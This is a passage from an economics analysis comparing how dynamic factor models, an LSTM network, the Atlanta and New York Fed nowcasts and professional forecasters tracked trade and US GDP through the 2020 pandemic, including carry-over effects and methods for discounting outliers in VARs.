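The DFM began to forecast a fall for the second quarter of 2020 in March and April, while the LSTM's forecast changed little until June. By July the DFM's forecast was about −24%, 7.6 points below the outcome of −16.5%, because it included the very poor figures for April and May but few of the better ones for June. The LSTM was only 1.7 points too low at that time. The DFM's forecast then rose by nearly 10 points and was close to the outcome by early September. Its average error over the whole period was 4.8 points, against 8.8 for the LSTM, so the DFM gained more accuracy by moving early than it lost by overshooting.

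UNCTAD's published nowcasts overestimated the fall by more. UNCTAD's *Global Merchandise Trade Nowcast May 2020* (2020), with data up to 5 May, put the second-quarter fall at 26.9%, and in June UNCTAD (2020) still pointed to a 27% drop. The official figure was 16.2% when it first appeared in UNCTAD's *Global Merchandise Trade Nowcast September 2020* (2020).

In June and July, Hopp's DFM was still forecasting a large contraction for the third quarter. The official second-quarter figure was not out yet, so the model was extending its own estimate for that quarter, which in July was nearly 8 points too low. The LSTM started at 1.5% in June, about 20 points below the outcome of 21.6%, but its forecast of slight growth was much better than the DFM's forecast of a second collapse. Both models revised sharply upwards in August and finished at 12.8%, so their different starting points no longer mattered,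 but both were still nearly 9 points too low. UNCTAD's published nowcast in mid-October, 13.7%, was also far too low.

The fourth quarter best supports Hopp's argument. Actual growth was 7.1%. At the end of September, the DFM extended the rebound and forecast 18%. Its forecasts never fell below 10.6%, and its final one was 14.3%. The LSTM forecast 4% until the end of September, rose to about 8% by early November and finished at 8.7%. Its average error was 1.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the DFM.

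An episode in April 2021 shows how much the last observation influences the DFM. Since mid-January, the model had forecast growth of about 11% for the first quarter of 2021. The official figure for the fourth quarter of 2020 was then well below the model's estimate, and Hopp reports that this pulled the first-quarter forecast down strongly. The DFM's final forecast was 1.6%, while actual growth was 6.7%. UNCTAD's *Global Merchandise and Services Trade Nowcast April 2021* (2021) forecast 2.1% for the same quarter on 6 April.

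The table sets out the forecasts for the four quarters after the contraction, with all growth rates in per cent.

| Quarter | Outcome | Previous quarter's outcome | DFM, early forecasts | DFM, final | LSTM, first forecast | LSTM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q3 | 21.6 | −16.5 | strongly negative | 12.8 | 1.5 | 12.8 |
| 2020:Q4 | 7.1 | 21.6 | up to 18 | 14.3 | 4 | 8.7 |
| 2021:Q1 | 6.7 | 7.1 | about 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
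| 2021:Q2 | 5.4 | 6.7 | over 10 | about 8 | 1 to 1.5 | 5.8 |

A forecaster who knew the previous quarter's official figure and repeated it would have missed by 38.1, 14.5, 0.4 and 1.3 points in these quarters. The LSTM's first forecasts missed by 20.1, 3.1, 3.3 and about 4. The LSTM's conservative start was much better for the two quarters after the collapse and worse for the next two, when growth had settled at a rate above the average. In practice, the forecaster would not have had the official figure at the start of each quarter because of the publication lag, and a model's own estimate can be a poor substitute, as it was in the DFM's early forecasts for 2021:Q2.

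Hopp considered the previous observation a sensible starting point in conditions like those of 2011 to 2019, when the median change in growth from one quarter to the next was 1.6 percentage points for goods export values, 0.8 for volumes and 1.5 for services. In the third quarter of 2020 the change was 38.1 points for values, about 24 times the median, and 29.3 points for volumes, about 37 times the median.

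Those medians show that the last value was a harmless starting point before 2020, but not that it was the best one. Changes between quarters are also small in a series that stays close to its mean. As the error formula showed, whether the last value beats the mean depends on persistence, which the medians do not measure.

### Average errors in all three series

The next table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points. Each figure averages the misses for one quarter, from the earliest estimate to the latest.

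| Quarter | Values, DFM | Values, LSTM | Volumes, DFM | Volumes, LSTM | Services, DFM | Services, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q2 | 4.83 | 8.84 | 6.71 | 6.63 | 9.10 | 12.95 |
| 2020:Q3 | 12.77 | 11.71 | 9.27 | 13.14 | 5.47 | 1.10 |
| 2020:Q4 | 6.54 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 7.66 | 7.67 |
| 2021:Q1 | 3.47 | 1.76 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| 2021:Q2 | 3.56 | 1.94 | 2.90 | 1.72 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
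| Average | 6.23 | 5.18 | 4.36 | 4.91 | 5.70 | 5.13 |

Hopp's working paper reverses the columns of its services table, so anyone who assumes the layout of the other two tables will attribute each model's errors to the other. The journal version, *Performance of LSTM neural networks in nowcasting global trade*, has the normal order and confirms the figures above, but it misprints the DFM's mean absolute error for 2021:Q2 as 26.6 points. The correct figure must be 2.66, because the RMSE for the same forecasts is 3.49 and a mean absolute error cannot exceed the RMSE.

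The LSTM has the lower mean absolute error in 10 of the 15 cells. It also has the lower RMSE in 10 cells, nine of them the same. The two measures give different results for the volumes forecast for 2020:Q2, where the LSTM is better only by mean absolute error, and the services forecast for 2020:Q4, where it is better only by RMSE. In both cases the mean absolute errors were almost equal.

The LSTM's advantage over the DFM is smaller when measured by the size of the errors than by the number of wins. Its mean absolute error over all 15 cells is 5.1 points, against 5.4 for the DFM, a difference of about 7%. The gap is this small because of the contraction in 2020:Q2, when the LSTM's average error over the three series was 9.5 points against 6.9 for the DFM. The LSTM was much worse for values and services that quarter and no better for volumes. Over the remaining four quarters its average error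 was 4.0 points against 5.1, so its larger error in 2020:Q2 offset more than half of its later gains.

Export volumes are the exception to the general result after the contraction. The DFM was more accurate in both remaining quarters of 2020, and on average over the five quarters. In the rebound of 2020:Q3, when volumes grew by 16.1%, its final forecast was 8.1% and the LSTM's was 4%. For most of the fourth-quarter forecasting period, the DFM stayed near 5%, close to the outcome of 3.8%, so it did not extrapolate the rebound wildly.

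One reason may be that the DFM underestimated the rebound. UNCTAD's *Global Merchandise Trade Nowcast December 2020* (2020) noted that official third-quarter figures for volumes were not yet available, and gave a nowcast of 8.1%, only about half of the actual rebound. A model that carries its last estimate forward therefore started from too low a figure.

### How certain the comparison is

Hopp used one-tailed t-tests on the errors within each quarter and found the LSTM significantly better in 6 of the 15 comparisons by mean absolute error and in 7 by RMSE. None of these results comes from the contraction, and in the rebound quarter the LSTM was significantly better only for services. Most of the significant results come from 2021, when shocks were much smaller.

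The tests also overstate the certainty of the results. A standard t-test assumes that errors are independent, but all the forecasts for a quarter are compared with the same outcome, and two forecasts a week apart use nearly the same data. If a model is 7 points too high this week, it will probably be about 7 points too high next week. If a quarter has 29 weekly errors and neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average is, by a common approximation, only as informative as the average of about 1.5 independent errors. The 0.9 is an assumption, but the correlation cannot be low for forecasts that stay at one level for months, as several of these did. A one-tailed test of whether the LSTM was better also cannot show where the DFM was significantly better.

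Counting wins avoids the weekly errors but leaves only 15 comparisons. If the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the LSTM would win at least 10 of them about 15% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because all three series cover the same pandemic and two of them measure the same goods.

Jackson and Rivera Greenwood (2026) handled this more carefully in *Nowcasting World Trade With a Multi-Region Factor Model*. They compared nowcasting models for world goods trade at fixed distances from the end of the quarter, so that each quarter supplied one error per model. They then used a Diebold–Mariano test, adjusted for small samples, to compare the accuracy of two sets of forecasts. For nowcasts made near the start of the quarter, their DFM with separate regional factors had a 39% lower RMSE over the twelve quarters of 2020–22 than a DFM with one global factor.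 Even this difference was not statistically significant at the usual levels (p = 0.14), and Hopp had only five quarters and mostly smaller differences.

### Separating the start from the reaction

The DFM and the LSTM start from different points and also differ in how strongly they react to new data. The DFM made the larger revision in about 70% of weeks, and the LSTM's revisions were on average a third as big. Hopp regarded smooth revisions as a merit in themselves, which is a separate question from accuracy. The difference in revisions makes it harder to compare the starting points, because a low average error may come from a good start, a cautious reaction or both.

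For volumes in the third quarter of 2020, the LSTM's forecasts stayed cautious well after the first one. Its mean absolute error was 13.14 points and its RMSE was 13.21. These are so close that the misses must have been nearly all the same size, so the LSTM must have forecast growth of about 3% from beginning to end, even as the data increasingly pointed to a strong rebound. It was reasonable to start near the mean in June, but the forecasts should have adjusted to the data instead of staying there until December.

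For services exports in the fourth quarter, by contrast, the reactive model, the DFM, started closer to the actual growth of 10.8%. Its first forecast was 8.4%, while the LSTM's was 1.1%. The DFM then lost this advantage through its revisions. Its forecast jumped to 13.6% the next week and rose for four more weeks, but by December it had fallen to a slight contraction. The LSTM's forecast rose slowly and finished at 4.4%. The two models' average errors were almost identical, at 7.66 and 7.67.

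The DFM's first forecast for services in the first quarter of 2021 was about −3.5%, after a quarter of very strong growth. Actual growth was 3.8%. The error probably came from the DFM's mistaken estimate for the fourth quarter, which it used because the official figure had not yet come out. The LSTM also started below zero, but by less than 1 point, and its forecast reached 2.6% by February. Starting close to the mean protected it from an error in estimating the previous quarter, which is a different danger from a shock that reverses.

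Averages over whole forecasting periods also give little weight to the earliest forecasts, which matter most for choosing a starting point. Judging by the vintage dates, Hopp had about 21 forecasts for the third quarter of 2020, only two of them made before August. If each forecast counts equally, those two, made while the DFM was extending the collapse, account for about a tenth of its average. The RMSE gives them more weight. For goods export values in that quarter, it was 16.2 points for the DFM and 12.3 for the LSTM, a wider gap than between their mean absolute errors (12.8 and 11.7).

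### Mean-filling as a separate choice

Some of the LSTM's caution comes from Hopp's use of the mean to fill missing data, which a forecaster could change without altering the network. The main alternative in the library is an autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model, which predicts each missing figure from the recent history of its own series. After a collapse in retail sales, for example, it might fill the next month with a smaller fall instead of average growth. In the weight formula, mean-filling gives each input's last observation a weight of zero, while ARMA-filling gives it a weight estimated from that input's history.

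In the earlier paper, Hopp used ARMA-filling for the ends of the series because it forecast better in the calm years before 2020. In the pandemic paper, Hopp used the mean and reported ARMA-filling as a check. ARMA-filling made the LSTM more reactive, most visibly in the early forecasts for the third quarter of 2020. Those forecasts were still much more conservative than the DFM's, and the later ones were close to the mean-filled version. The filling method therefore explains part of the difference in starting points, but not most of it. Hopp charted the forecasts from the check but gave no average errors, so the check does not show how much accuracy mean-filling gained or lost.

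A more direct test would keep one model and change only its start, for instance by resetting the DFM's factor to its average at the beginning of each quarter. Hopp instead compared a cautious network with a DFM that lacked the protections against outliers that some later versions have. The DFM had a single common factor and used the standard Kalman filter, which responds to surprises in proportion to their size. A better DFM might have kept the early warning of the contraction without the overshoots.

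Machine learning has beaten factor models on world trade in other work, but again with several changes made at once. In *Nowcasting World Trade with Machine Learning*, Chinn, Meunier and Stumpner (2023) outperformed a DFM with a method that selects the most useful indicators, extracts factors from them and then applies machine learning. They found that selection and factor extraction each improved accuracy significantly, and neither step involves starting the forecast near the mean.

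Jackson and Rivera Greenwood's results offer better support for a cautious start, because they include a simple autoregression, which gives the latest trade figure less weight at longer horizons. About seven weeks before a quarter began, the single-factor DFM's RMSE in 2020–22 was some 60% higher than the autoregression's, based on the ratios they report for each against their regional model. With no data yet on the quarter itself, the DFM's forecast carried forward its estimate of the state of the whole economy. The gap narrowed as indicators arrived, and by the last month of the quarter the DFM was 20% better.

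The regional DFM was also less accurate than the autoregression at that earliest stage, by 32%, although with so few quarters the difference could be chance. Four weeks later, still before the quarter had begun, the single-factor model was still much worse than the autoregression, but the regional model was 8% better. Jackson and Rivera Greenwood attribute its advantage over the single-factor model to regional detail. Chinese trade fell first in early 2020 and was recovering by the spring. The single-factor model treated the early Chinese fall mostly as noise and later gave too much weight to weak European data, whereas the regional model could account for a shock that had started in China and was already fading there.

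## US GDP in 2020: what the published nowcasts did

Hopp tested the export models in retrospect, on data saved at the time. For US GDP, several institutions published weekly nowcasts throughout 2020, so their accuracy can be judged without hindsight. The two best-known models belong to the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and New York. In October they were more than 20 percentage points apart on the third quarter, and Atlanta's higher figure was closer to the outcome. In December they disagreed about the fourth quarter, and New York's lower figure was closer. Growth rates below are annual rates unless stated otherwise, and misses are measured from BEA's advance estimates.

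### How each forecaster starts a quarter

The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, forecasts 13 components of GDP separately and adds them up (Higgins 2014). For most components it averages two forecasts, one of which uses only the last five quarterly values of all 13 components. James Hamilton, in a passage that the economics blog Econbrowser quoted in October 2020, explained that a statistical prior pulls the coefficients of this forecast towards a random walk, in which the best guess for next quarter's equipment investment is close to this quarter's figure. The forecast therefore stays near the latest level, so it points to roughly zero growth even after a collapse in investment.

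The other forecast is a "bridge equation", which turns monthly data into a quarterly growth rate. *Some Background on GDPNow* (Higgins, 2019) gives an example for business structures. In early October 2019, construction spending was available for July and August. GDPNow forecast September from a common factor extracted from a large set of monthly indicators, then compared the three-month average with that of the previous quarter. After adding drilling and mining, this gave a fall of 13.5%. The quarterly forecast was a fall of 2.4%. GDPNow gave the bridge equation a weight of 94% and the quarterly forecast 6%, for a combined fall of 12.8%.

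In the equation Higgins gives for the common factor, about 43% of a surprise in one month remains three months later, and about 29% after six. A very bad month therefore also lowers the forecasts for the months that have no data yet.

The weights on the two forecasts differ by component and change as data arrive. On 30 July 2019, the first day of the nowcast for that year's third quarter, the monthly data had a weight of 25% for business structures, 40% for goods exports and 100% for consumer spending. The random walk therefore had no direct influence on the starting estimate for consumer spending, which makes up 68% of GDP.

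The New York Fed's dynamic factor model estimates overall activity and derives GDP from that, without forecasting the components. The bank begins reporting on a quarter about a month before the quarter opens, according to its note reprinted in a review of economic conditions by Virginia Tech (2020). GDPNow begins about a month into the quarter, just after BEA publishes its first GDP figure for the previous one. Its first estimate therefore draws on about two more months of data than New York's, so comparing the two first estimates would be unfair.

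The St. Louis Fed takes a third approach. According to Econbrowser, it starts from the consensus of the Blue Chip survey of forecasters and adds the surprises in each major data release, so its starting estimate includes what those forecasters know that is not yet in the statistics.

### Carry-over

Because quarterly growth compares three-month averages, a quarter that ends above its own average, as the second quarter of 2020 did for consumer spending, implies growth in the next one even if nothing further happens. Economists call this carry-over:

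carry-over = ((last month's level ÷ the quarter's average level)⁴ − 1) × 100

In *US Monthly GDP Index for June 2020*, written for the data company IHS Markit, Herzon and Navin (2020) estimated that GDP rose 4.4% in May and 5.0% in June. If April is 100, May is 104.4 and June is 109.6, so June was 4.7% above the second-quarter average of 104.7. If GDP had stayed at its June level from July to September, third-quarter growth would have been about 20% at an annual rate, the highest on record. Herzon and Navin's own figure was 20.4%.

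This was public knowledge when the second-quarter figure came out. On 31 July the blog Calculated Risk (2020), in *Early Q3 GDP Forecasts*, warned that GDP would show a significant increase even if activity stayed at its June level.

Carry-over can also be negative, as it was after March 2020, and estimates of it change when the data are revised. A month later, IHS Markit's *US Monthly GDP Index for July 2020* (2020) revised the increases for May and June up to 4.6% and 5.7%, which raises June's carry-over to about 23%.

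### The first quarter: a gap in the data

GDPNow's last estimate for the first quarter of 2020 was −1.0%, and BEA reported −4.8%. The Atlanta Fed called the miss of 3.8 points easily the largest on record for a final GDPNow estimate and traced it to one number, the 9.5% fall in consumer spending on services in March alone (not annualised). GDPNow had March data for only a few services, such as electricity, gas and restaurant meals. With the right figure for the other services, it would have slightly overstated the fall in consumer spending.

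The last value and the mean were almost equal here, so the choice between them made no difference, but outside information did. Forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey in early April expected −3.3%, and a CNBC survey shortly before the release gave −5.3%. The New York Fed's model still put growth at +1.5% on 3 April, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 slumps to -0.4%* (2020).

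### The second quarter: a jobs report and two different paths

On the same day, the New York model's nowcast for second-quarter GDP growth was −0.4%, more than 32 percentage points above the outcome. This was the largest error from the conservative start.

GDPNow's first estimate for the second quarter, on 30 April, was −12.1% (Atlanta Fed, 2020). This was well below the last value of −4.8%, probably mostly because of carry-over from March. If services spending was flat in January and February and then fell by 9.5% in March, its March level was 6.5% below the quarter's average. If it then stayed at that level, second-quarter services spending would fall at an annual rate of about 24%, which would take about 11 points off GDP growth. Consumer spending accounted for 11.2 points of GDPNow's estimated fall.

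When the April jobs report came out on 8 May, GDPNow dropped from −17.6% to −34.9%. New York's estimate fell from −9.33% to −31.22%, according to ForexLive's *NY Fed Nowcast plunges to -31.22% after jobs report*. Both were then within about 2 points of the outcome, more than eleven weeks before BEA published it, but both later moved away from it. The table compares the two models on the same day or a few days apart.

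| Date (2020) | Quarter | GDPNow (%) | New York Fed (%) | Outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Q2 | −34.9 | −31.2 | −32.9 |
| 29 May | Q2 | −51.2 | −35.5 | −32.9 |
| 9–12 June | Q2 | −48.5 | −25.9 | −32.9 |
| 17–19 June | Q2 | −45.5 | −19.0 | −32.9 |
| Last estimate | Q2 | −32.1 | −13.7 | −32.9 |
| 31 July | Q3 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 33.1 |
| 28 August | Q3 | 28.9 | 15.3 | 33.1 |
| 17–18 September | Q3 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 33.1 |
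| 16–20 October | Q3 | 35.3 | 13.8 | 33.1 |
| 30 October | Q4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 9–11 December | Q4 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

GDPNow at first overestimated the fall in GDP. April's retail sales and industrial production figures lowered its estimate to −42.8% in mid-May, and the full consumer spending figures lowered it to −51.2% on 29 May. The estimate reached its lowest point, −53.8%, on 4 June. By then the model had most of the data for April, the worst month, but little for May and June, so it filled in those months using a factor that still reflected the collapse. The estimate recovered as figures for the better months arrived, and the final one was 0.8 points from the outcome.

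The Atlanta Fed had also made GDPNow more reactive to extreme data. The model had previously replaced any monthly observation more than ten interquartile ranges from its median before estimating the factor. (The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data.) Some March figures, including one for unemployment claims, were beyond that limit. From 30 April the bank kept them, according to its *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025), which also lists earlier changes to the model. Replacing them would have weakened the signal of a real collapse.

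*Q2 GDP Forecasts* (Calculated Risk, 2020) shows that the New York Fed's model was more accurate than GDPNow at the end of May. Then the economy began to reopen. In the first week of June, positive surprises in jobs, surveys and trade raised New York's estimate by 10 points, to −25.5% (Sengezer, 2020, *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%*). That week's jobs report raised GDPNow by less than 5 points. New York's estimate kept rising and ended more than 19 points too high.

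A likely reason is that GDPNow counts spending month by month, so a better May can offset April's losses only by the amount that people actually spent. In the New York Fed's model, better-than-expected data raise the estimate of overall activity by an amount based on past experience. A jump in employment well above the model's forecast usually means that the economy is strong, but in June 2020 it meant only that the economy was less weak than in April.

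Reacting to the data was more accurate in this quarter than staying at the mean, even though GDPNow overshot. GDPNow missed by 21 points at its worst, while a forecast of the mean would have missed by 35.

### The third quarter: two very different starts

The New York Fed raised its third-quarter estimate by 24.5 points in its 5 June report. A week later the estimate was −12.5%, according to Calculated Risk. The second-quarter estimate barely moved that week. If the third-quarter estimate was equally stable, the model had put third-quarter growth at about −37% on the data available at the end of May, when its estimate for the second quarter was −35.5%. That would make it almost exactly a last-value forecast, with the model's own estimate of the unfinished second quarter as the last value.

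A third-quarter forecast of −37% required activity to keep collapsing after April. If activity had stayed at its April level through September, the second and third quarters would have had the same average and growth would have been zero. The estimate then rose with each batch of data, to −1.9% on 19 June, 10.1% on 10 July and 16.8% on 31 July.

GDPNow published its first estimate for the third quarter, +11.9%, on 31 July, the day after BEA reported −32.9% for the second. The estimate was roughly midway between the mean and Herzon and Navin's 20.4%, so GDPNow neither followed the last value nor used the full carry-over. It was also below the 18.0% consensus reported in investingLive's *Atlanta Fed starts off Q3 GDP tracker at +11.9%* (2020). The New York Fed's estimate that day, 16.8%, was closer to the outcome.

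On 3 August GDPNow rose to 19.6%, closing most of the gap to the carry-over. The rise came mainly from the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) monthly survey of manufacturing, according to FXStreet's *Atlanta Fed's GDPNow improves to 19.6% for Q3* (2020). The survey changed the factor, which changed the forecasts for every month without data. GDPNow passed 30% in September and finished at 37.0%, 3.9 points too high.

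New York's estimate stayed between about 14% and 17% from the end of July. Axios (2020) attributed the difference between the nowcasts to their inputs. The New York model gave less weight to the ISM surveys and more to foreign trade, which looked bad because the US was importing large amounts of medical equipment from China. Three weeks before the release, Econbrowser cited a Deutsche Bank study and noted that in normal times one would trust GDPNow more at that stage.

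A simple calculation from monthly GDP was more accurate than either model. According to IHS Markit's *US Monthly GDP Index for August 2020* (2020), August output was 33.9% above the second-quarter average at an annual rate. Assuming almost no change in September, the company forecast third-quarter growth of 32.8%, 0.3 points below the outcome.

The conservative estimate was the right choice in June, when the alternative was to extend the collapse. It was a mistake by September, when two of the quarter's three months were nearly complete and the New York model was still more than 18 percentage points too low.

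### The fourth quarter: a good start and a late overshoot

US GDP grew at a record annualized rate of 33.1% in the third quarter of 2020, so a last-value forecast for the fourth quarter was also 33.1%. GDPNow's first estimate was 2.2%, as Sengezer (2020) reported on 30 October. IHS Markit estimated that monthly GDP rose by 1.5% in July, 0.6% in August and hardly at all in September, which left September only about 0.2% above the quarter's average. If GDP had stayed at its September level, this carry-over alone would have produced annualized fourth-quarter growth of roughly 0.8%, compared with 20% or more a quarter earlier.

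GDPNow then rose to 5.4% on 17 November, 11.0% by 25 November and 11.2% on 9 December. Much of the increase came from private investment, whose forecast growth rose from 27.4% on 17 November to 46.7% by the end of the month, according to ForexLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow estimate for 4Q growth ticks up to 11.1%* (2020). The forecast for consumer spending growth also rose, from 2.6% to 6.2%. GDPNow reacted too strongly to the autumn data. It had not extended the summer rebound, because a model that did so would have started high, and GDPNow started 1.8 points below the outcome.

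Calculated Risk (2020) listed other estimates from the same week in December. The New York Fed estimated 2.5%, Goldman Sachs 5.0% and Merrill Lynch 6.0%, all within 2 points of the outcome. GDPNow's estimate was more than 7 points too high.

The New York Fed's model gave reasonable fourth-quarter estimates from the start. FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast edges higher to 15.6% for Q3* (2020) reports an estimate of 7.4% on 4 September, up 0.2 points in the week, and the estimate then drifted down. But the first estimate, 7.2%, may have been reasonable partly because the model underestimated third-quarter growth. The model put the third quarter at 15.3% at the time, so its fourth-quarter estimate kept about 38% of the third quarter's distance from the mean. With the correct third-quarter figure, the same share would have given a first estimate of 14%.

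Caution clearly paid in this quarter, both at the start and in the response to later data.

### The New York model of 2023, rerun on 2020

The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 and replaced the model in 2023. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model, which has several protections against extreme data, would have estimated in 2020. Its final estimates for the two extreme quarters, −36.4% for the second and 24.9% for the third, were much better than the old model's. Its estimate for the first quarter was +0.6%, which was 5.4 points too high, and its estimate for the fourth was 3.4%.

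It swung more widely on the way to those estimates than either published model did. Its estimate for the second quarter started at 1.4% and had fallen to −16.4% by mid-April, after two regional manufacturing surveys. The jobs data for April then took it to −143.1%. That is impossible, because the annual rate would be −100% even if the economy stopped producing altogether, but the model is linear in growth rates and has no such floor. A week later the estimate was −105.4%, and it did not settle until the summer.

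The nowcast for the third quarter started at −54.1%. If the second-quarter estimate was still near −105% then, the model was carrying over only about half of its distance from the mean, which is fairly strong shrinkage. The start was still very poor because the second-quarter estimate was so extreme. The May jobs data then raised the third-quarter nowcast by 92 points in one step, to +38.0%. It peaked at +51.0% on 2 July, fell to +27.0% when the bank's quarterly re-estimation changed the parameters, and was close to 25% from early September.

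The reconstruction also gives ranges that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. In the second quarter these were never more than about 6.5 points wide, although the central estimate was at one stage 110 points from the outcome. By the end of each quarter the range was less than 3 points wide, and both times the outcome fell outside it. The new model's final estimates were good, but its ranges were much too narrow.

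The model also benefited from hindsight. The researchers gave it a COVID factor that operates only from March to September 2020, and nobody in April 2020 could have known when to switch that factor off.

### Forecasters who could read the news

The Philadelphia Fed surveys a few dozen economists every quarter for its Survey of Professional Forecasters. The economists can use models, but they can also take account of closures, reopenings and other news. The next table shows their median forecasts and the month of each survey.

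| Quarter | February (%) | May (%) | August (%) | November (%) | Outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q2 | 2.1 | −32.2 | | | −32.9 |
| 2020:Q3 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 19.1 | | 33.1 |
| 2020:Q4 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The May figures, from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), are the most useful for judging a starting point. The economists surveyed expected GDP to fall enormously in the second quarter and rise in the third. A few weeks later, the New York Fed's model projected a third-quarter fall almost as large as the one it estimated for the second. The survey's third-quarter forecast was off by 22.5 percentage points, and the starting point implied by the model was off by about 70. Data on the April collapse were available for both forecasts, but only the economists could take into account that lockdowns were temporary and that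 some were already ending.

On average, the forecasters put the chance of another fall in GDP in the third quarter at 43.8%. By August, that had dropped to 11.9% in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), and the median growth forecast was 19.1%. This was slightly below IHS Markit's estimate of the carry-over from June, made at the start of August, so the typical forecaster was in effect assuming that the recovery would stall. The forecast was 14 points too low, partly because GDP grew in July and August and partly because later data showed a stronger June.

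The three later surveys all came within 2.5 points of the advance estimate for the fourth quarter, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) matched it exactly. Even the May forecast, made before anyone knew the size of the rebound, was closer than GDPNow's December forecast.

Some individual forecasters did better still. Calculated Risk recorded that in mid-June Goldman Sachs expected −33% for the second quarter, +33% for the third and +8% for the fourth. The first two were almost exactly right, but many banks published forecasts, and one was likely to come close by luck. In the same week Merrill Lynch forecast −35% for the second quarter and +20% for the third.

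### The weight on the previous quarter

The weight formula puts these starts on a common scale. The table uses 2.3% as the mean and compares each early estimate with the previous quarter's growth, which is the official figure if there was one and otherwise the forecaster's own estimate. The New York start for the third quarter is the approximate one inferred above.

| Early estimate | Forecast (%) | Previous quarter (%) | Implied weight | Miss (points) | Miss of the mean forecast |
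|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2, GDPNow, 30 April | −12.1 | −4.8 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 35.2 |
| Q3, survey, May | 10.6 | −32.2 | −0.24 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Q3, New York Fed, end of May | about −37 | −35.5 | about 1.0 | about 70 | 30.8 |
| Q3, GDPNow, 31 July | 11.9 | −32.9 | −0.27 | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Q4, survey, August | 5.8 | 19.1 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Q4, New York Fed, end of August | 7.2 | 15.3 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
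| Q4, GDPNow, 30 October | 2.2 | 33.1 | 0.00 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In the second quarter, the forecast with a weight of 2 beat the mean because the economy was still shrinking. In the third quarter, the forecasts on the opposite side of the mean from the last value beat the mean by 8 to 10 points, while the forecast that extended the collapse missed by more than twice as much as the mean did. In the fourth quarter, no forecast beat the mean, and the errors grew with the weight.

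GDPNow's weight went from 2.0 to −0.27 to zero within six months, and each change was in the right direction. This sequence came largely from the monthly data, which showed activity far below the quarter's average in March, well above it in June and almost level with it in September. No rule based on quarterly growth alone would have produced it.

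## How models can discount an extreme observation

Many forecasting models rely more on past values than GDPNow does. From spring 2020, econometricians proposed several ways to keep the pandemic from distorting these models' forecasts. Most of these methods protect a model's estimated coefficients, but few change the value from which the next forecast starts.

### Coefficients and starting values

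Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, show the difference with a one-line autoregression. If all values are distances from the mean, the forecast h periods ahead is:

forecast = ρʰ × last value

An outlier in the past data can distort the estimate of ρ. Leaving it out of the estimation removes the distortion, but if the outlier is also the last value, the forecast still multiplies ρ by it.

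GDP growth in 2020 shows the size of both effects. Suppose a forecaster has 100 ordinary quarters (25 years) of data with a standard deviation of 2 points, a persistence of 0.3 and a mean of 2.3%. To estimate ρ, the forecaster multiplies each quarter's distance from the mean by the next quarter's, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared distances. For the ordinary quarters this gives 120 ÷ 400 = 0.3. The fall in the second quarter of 2020 adds one pair of distances, −7.1 and −35.2, and raises the estimate to 370 ÷ 450 = 0.82. The rebound adds the pair −35.2 and 30.8, and lowers it to −0.42.

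The table shows the resulting forecasts, using advance estimates throughout.

| Treatment of the extreme quarters | ρ for the Q3 forecast | Q3 forecast (%) | ρ for the Q4 forecast | Q4 forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.82 | −26.6 | −0.42 | −10.7 |
| Left out of the estimation | 0.30 | −8.3 | 0.30 | 11.5 |
| Missing in both estimation and forecast | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
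| Outcome | | 33.1 | | 4.0 |

Leaving the second quarter out of the estimation improves the third-quarter forecast by 18 points, but the forecast is still 10.6 points below the mean. If the forecaster also treats the second quarter as missing, the latest usable figure is from the first quarter, two periods back. That figure has a weight of only 0.09, so the forecast is almost the mean. This is the only one of the three treatments that produces a conservative start.

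### Estimating without 2020, or with less of it

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts each of several series from the past values of all of them. Schorfheide and Song had developed a VAR that combines monthly and quarterly data, and in 2020 they found that it nowcast poorly when they kept re-estimating it. It did much better when they fixed the coefficients at their end-of-2019 values and used the new data only as inputs, so the extreme figures still entered the forecasts at full size.

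Koop, McIntyre and colleagues (2021) tried the same strategy on a similar model in *Nowcasting 'True' Monthly US GDP During the Pandemic*. They compared 12 versions, combining three error distributions (normal, fat-tailed and one with explicit outliers), constant or changing volatility, and coefficients either fixed or re-estimated every month. Their original model, with normal errors and constant volatility, gave point nowcasts at least as good as those from any other version. They attribute this to the model's lack of robustness to outliers, which econometricians usually consider a fault but which made the model react strongly to the new data. That strong reaction was right because much of the extreme data in a nowcast comes from the quarter being estimated.

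A weakness of the test is that Koop and colleagues could not calculate the nowcasts' errors, because the target was "true" GDP, an unobserved figure that reconciles the spending and income measures of GDP. They instead judged how quickly and accurately the nowcasts captured the fall and rebound in the official data.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the pandemic months in the estimation but allow their shocks to be much larger:

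value now = constant + effect of past values + s × ordinary shock

The scale s is 1 through February 2020. Lenza and Primiceri estimate it at about 17, 70 and 20 for March, April and May 2020. They divide each month's data by its s before estimating the coefficients, which gives each month's squared error a weight of 1 ÷ s². So April 2020 counts about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month.

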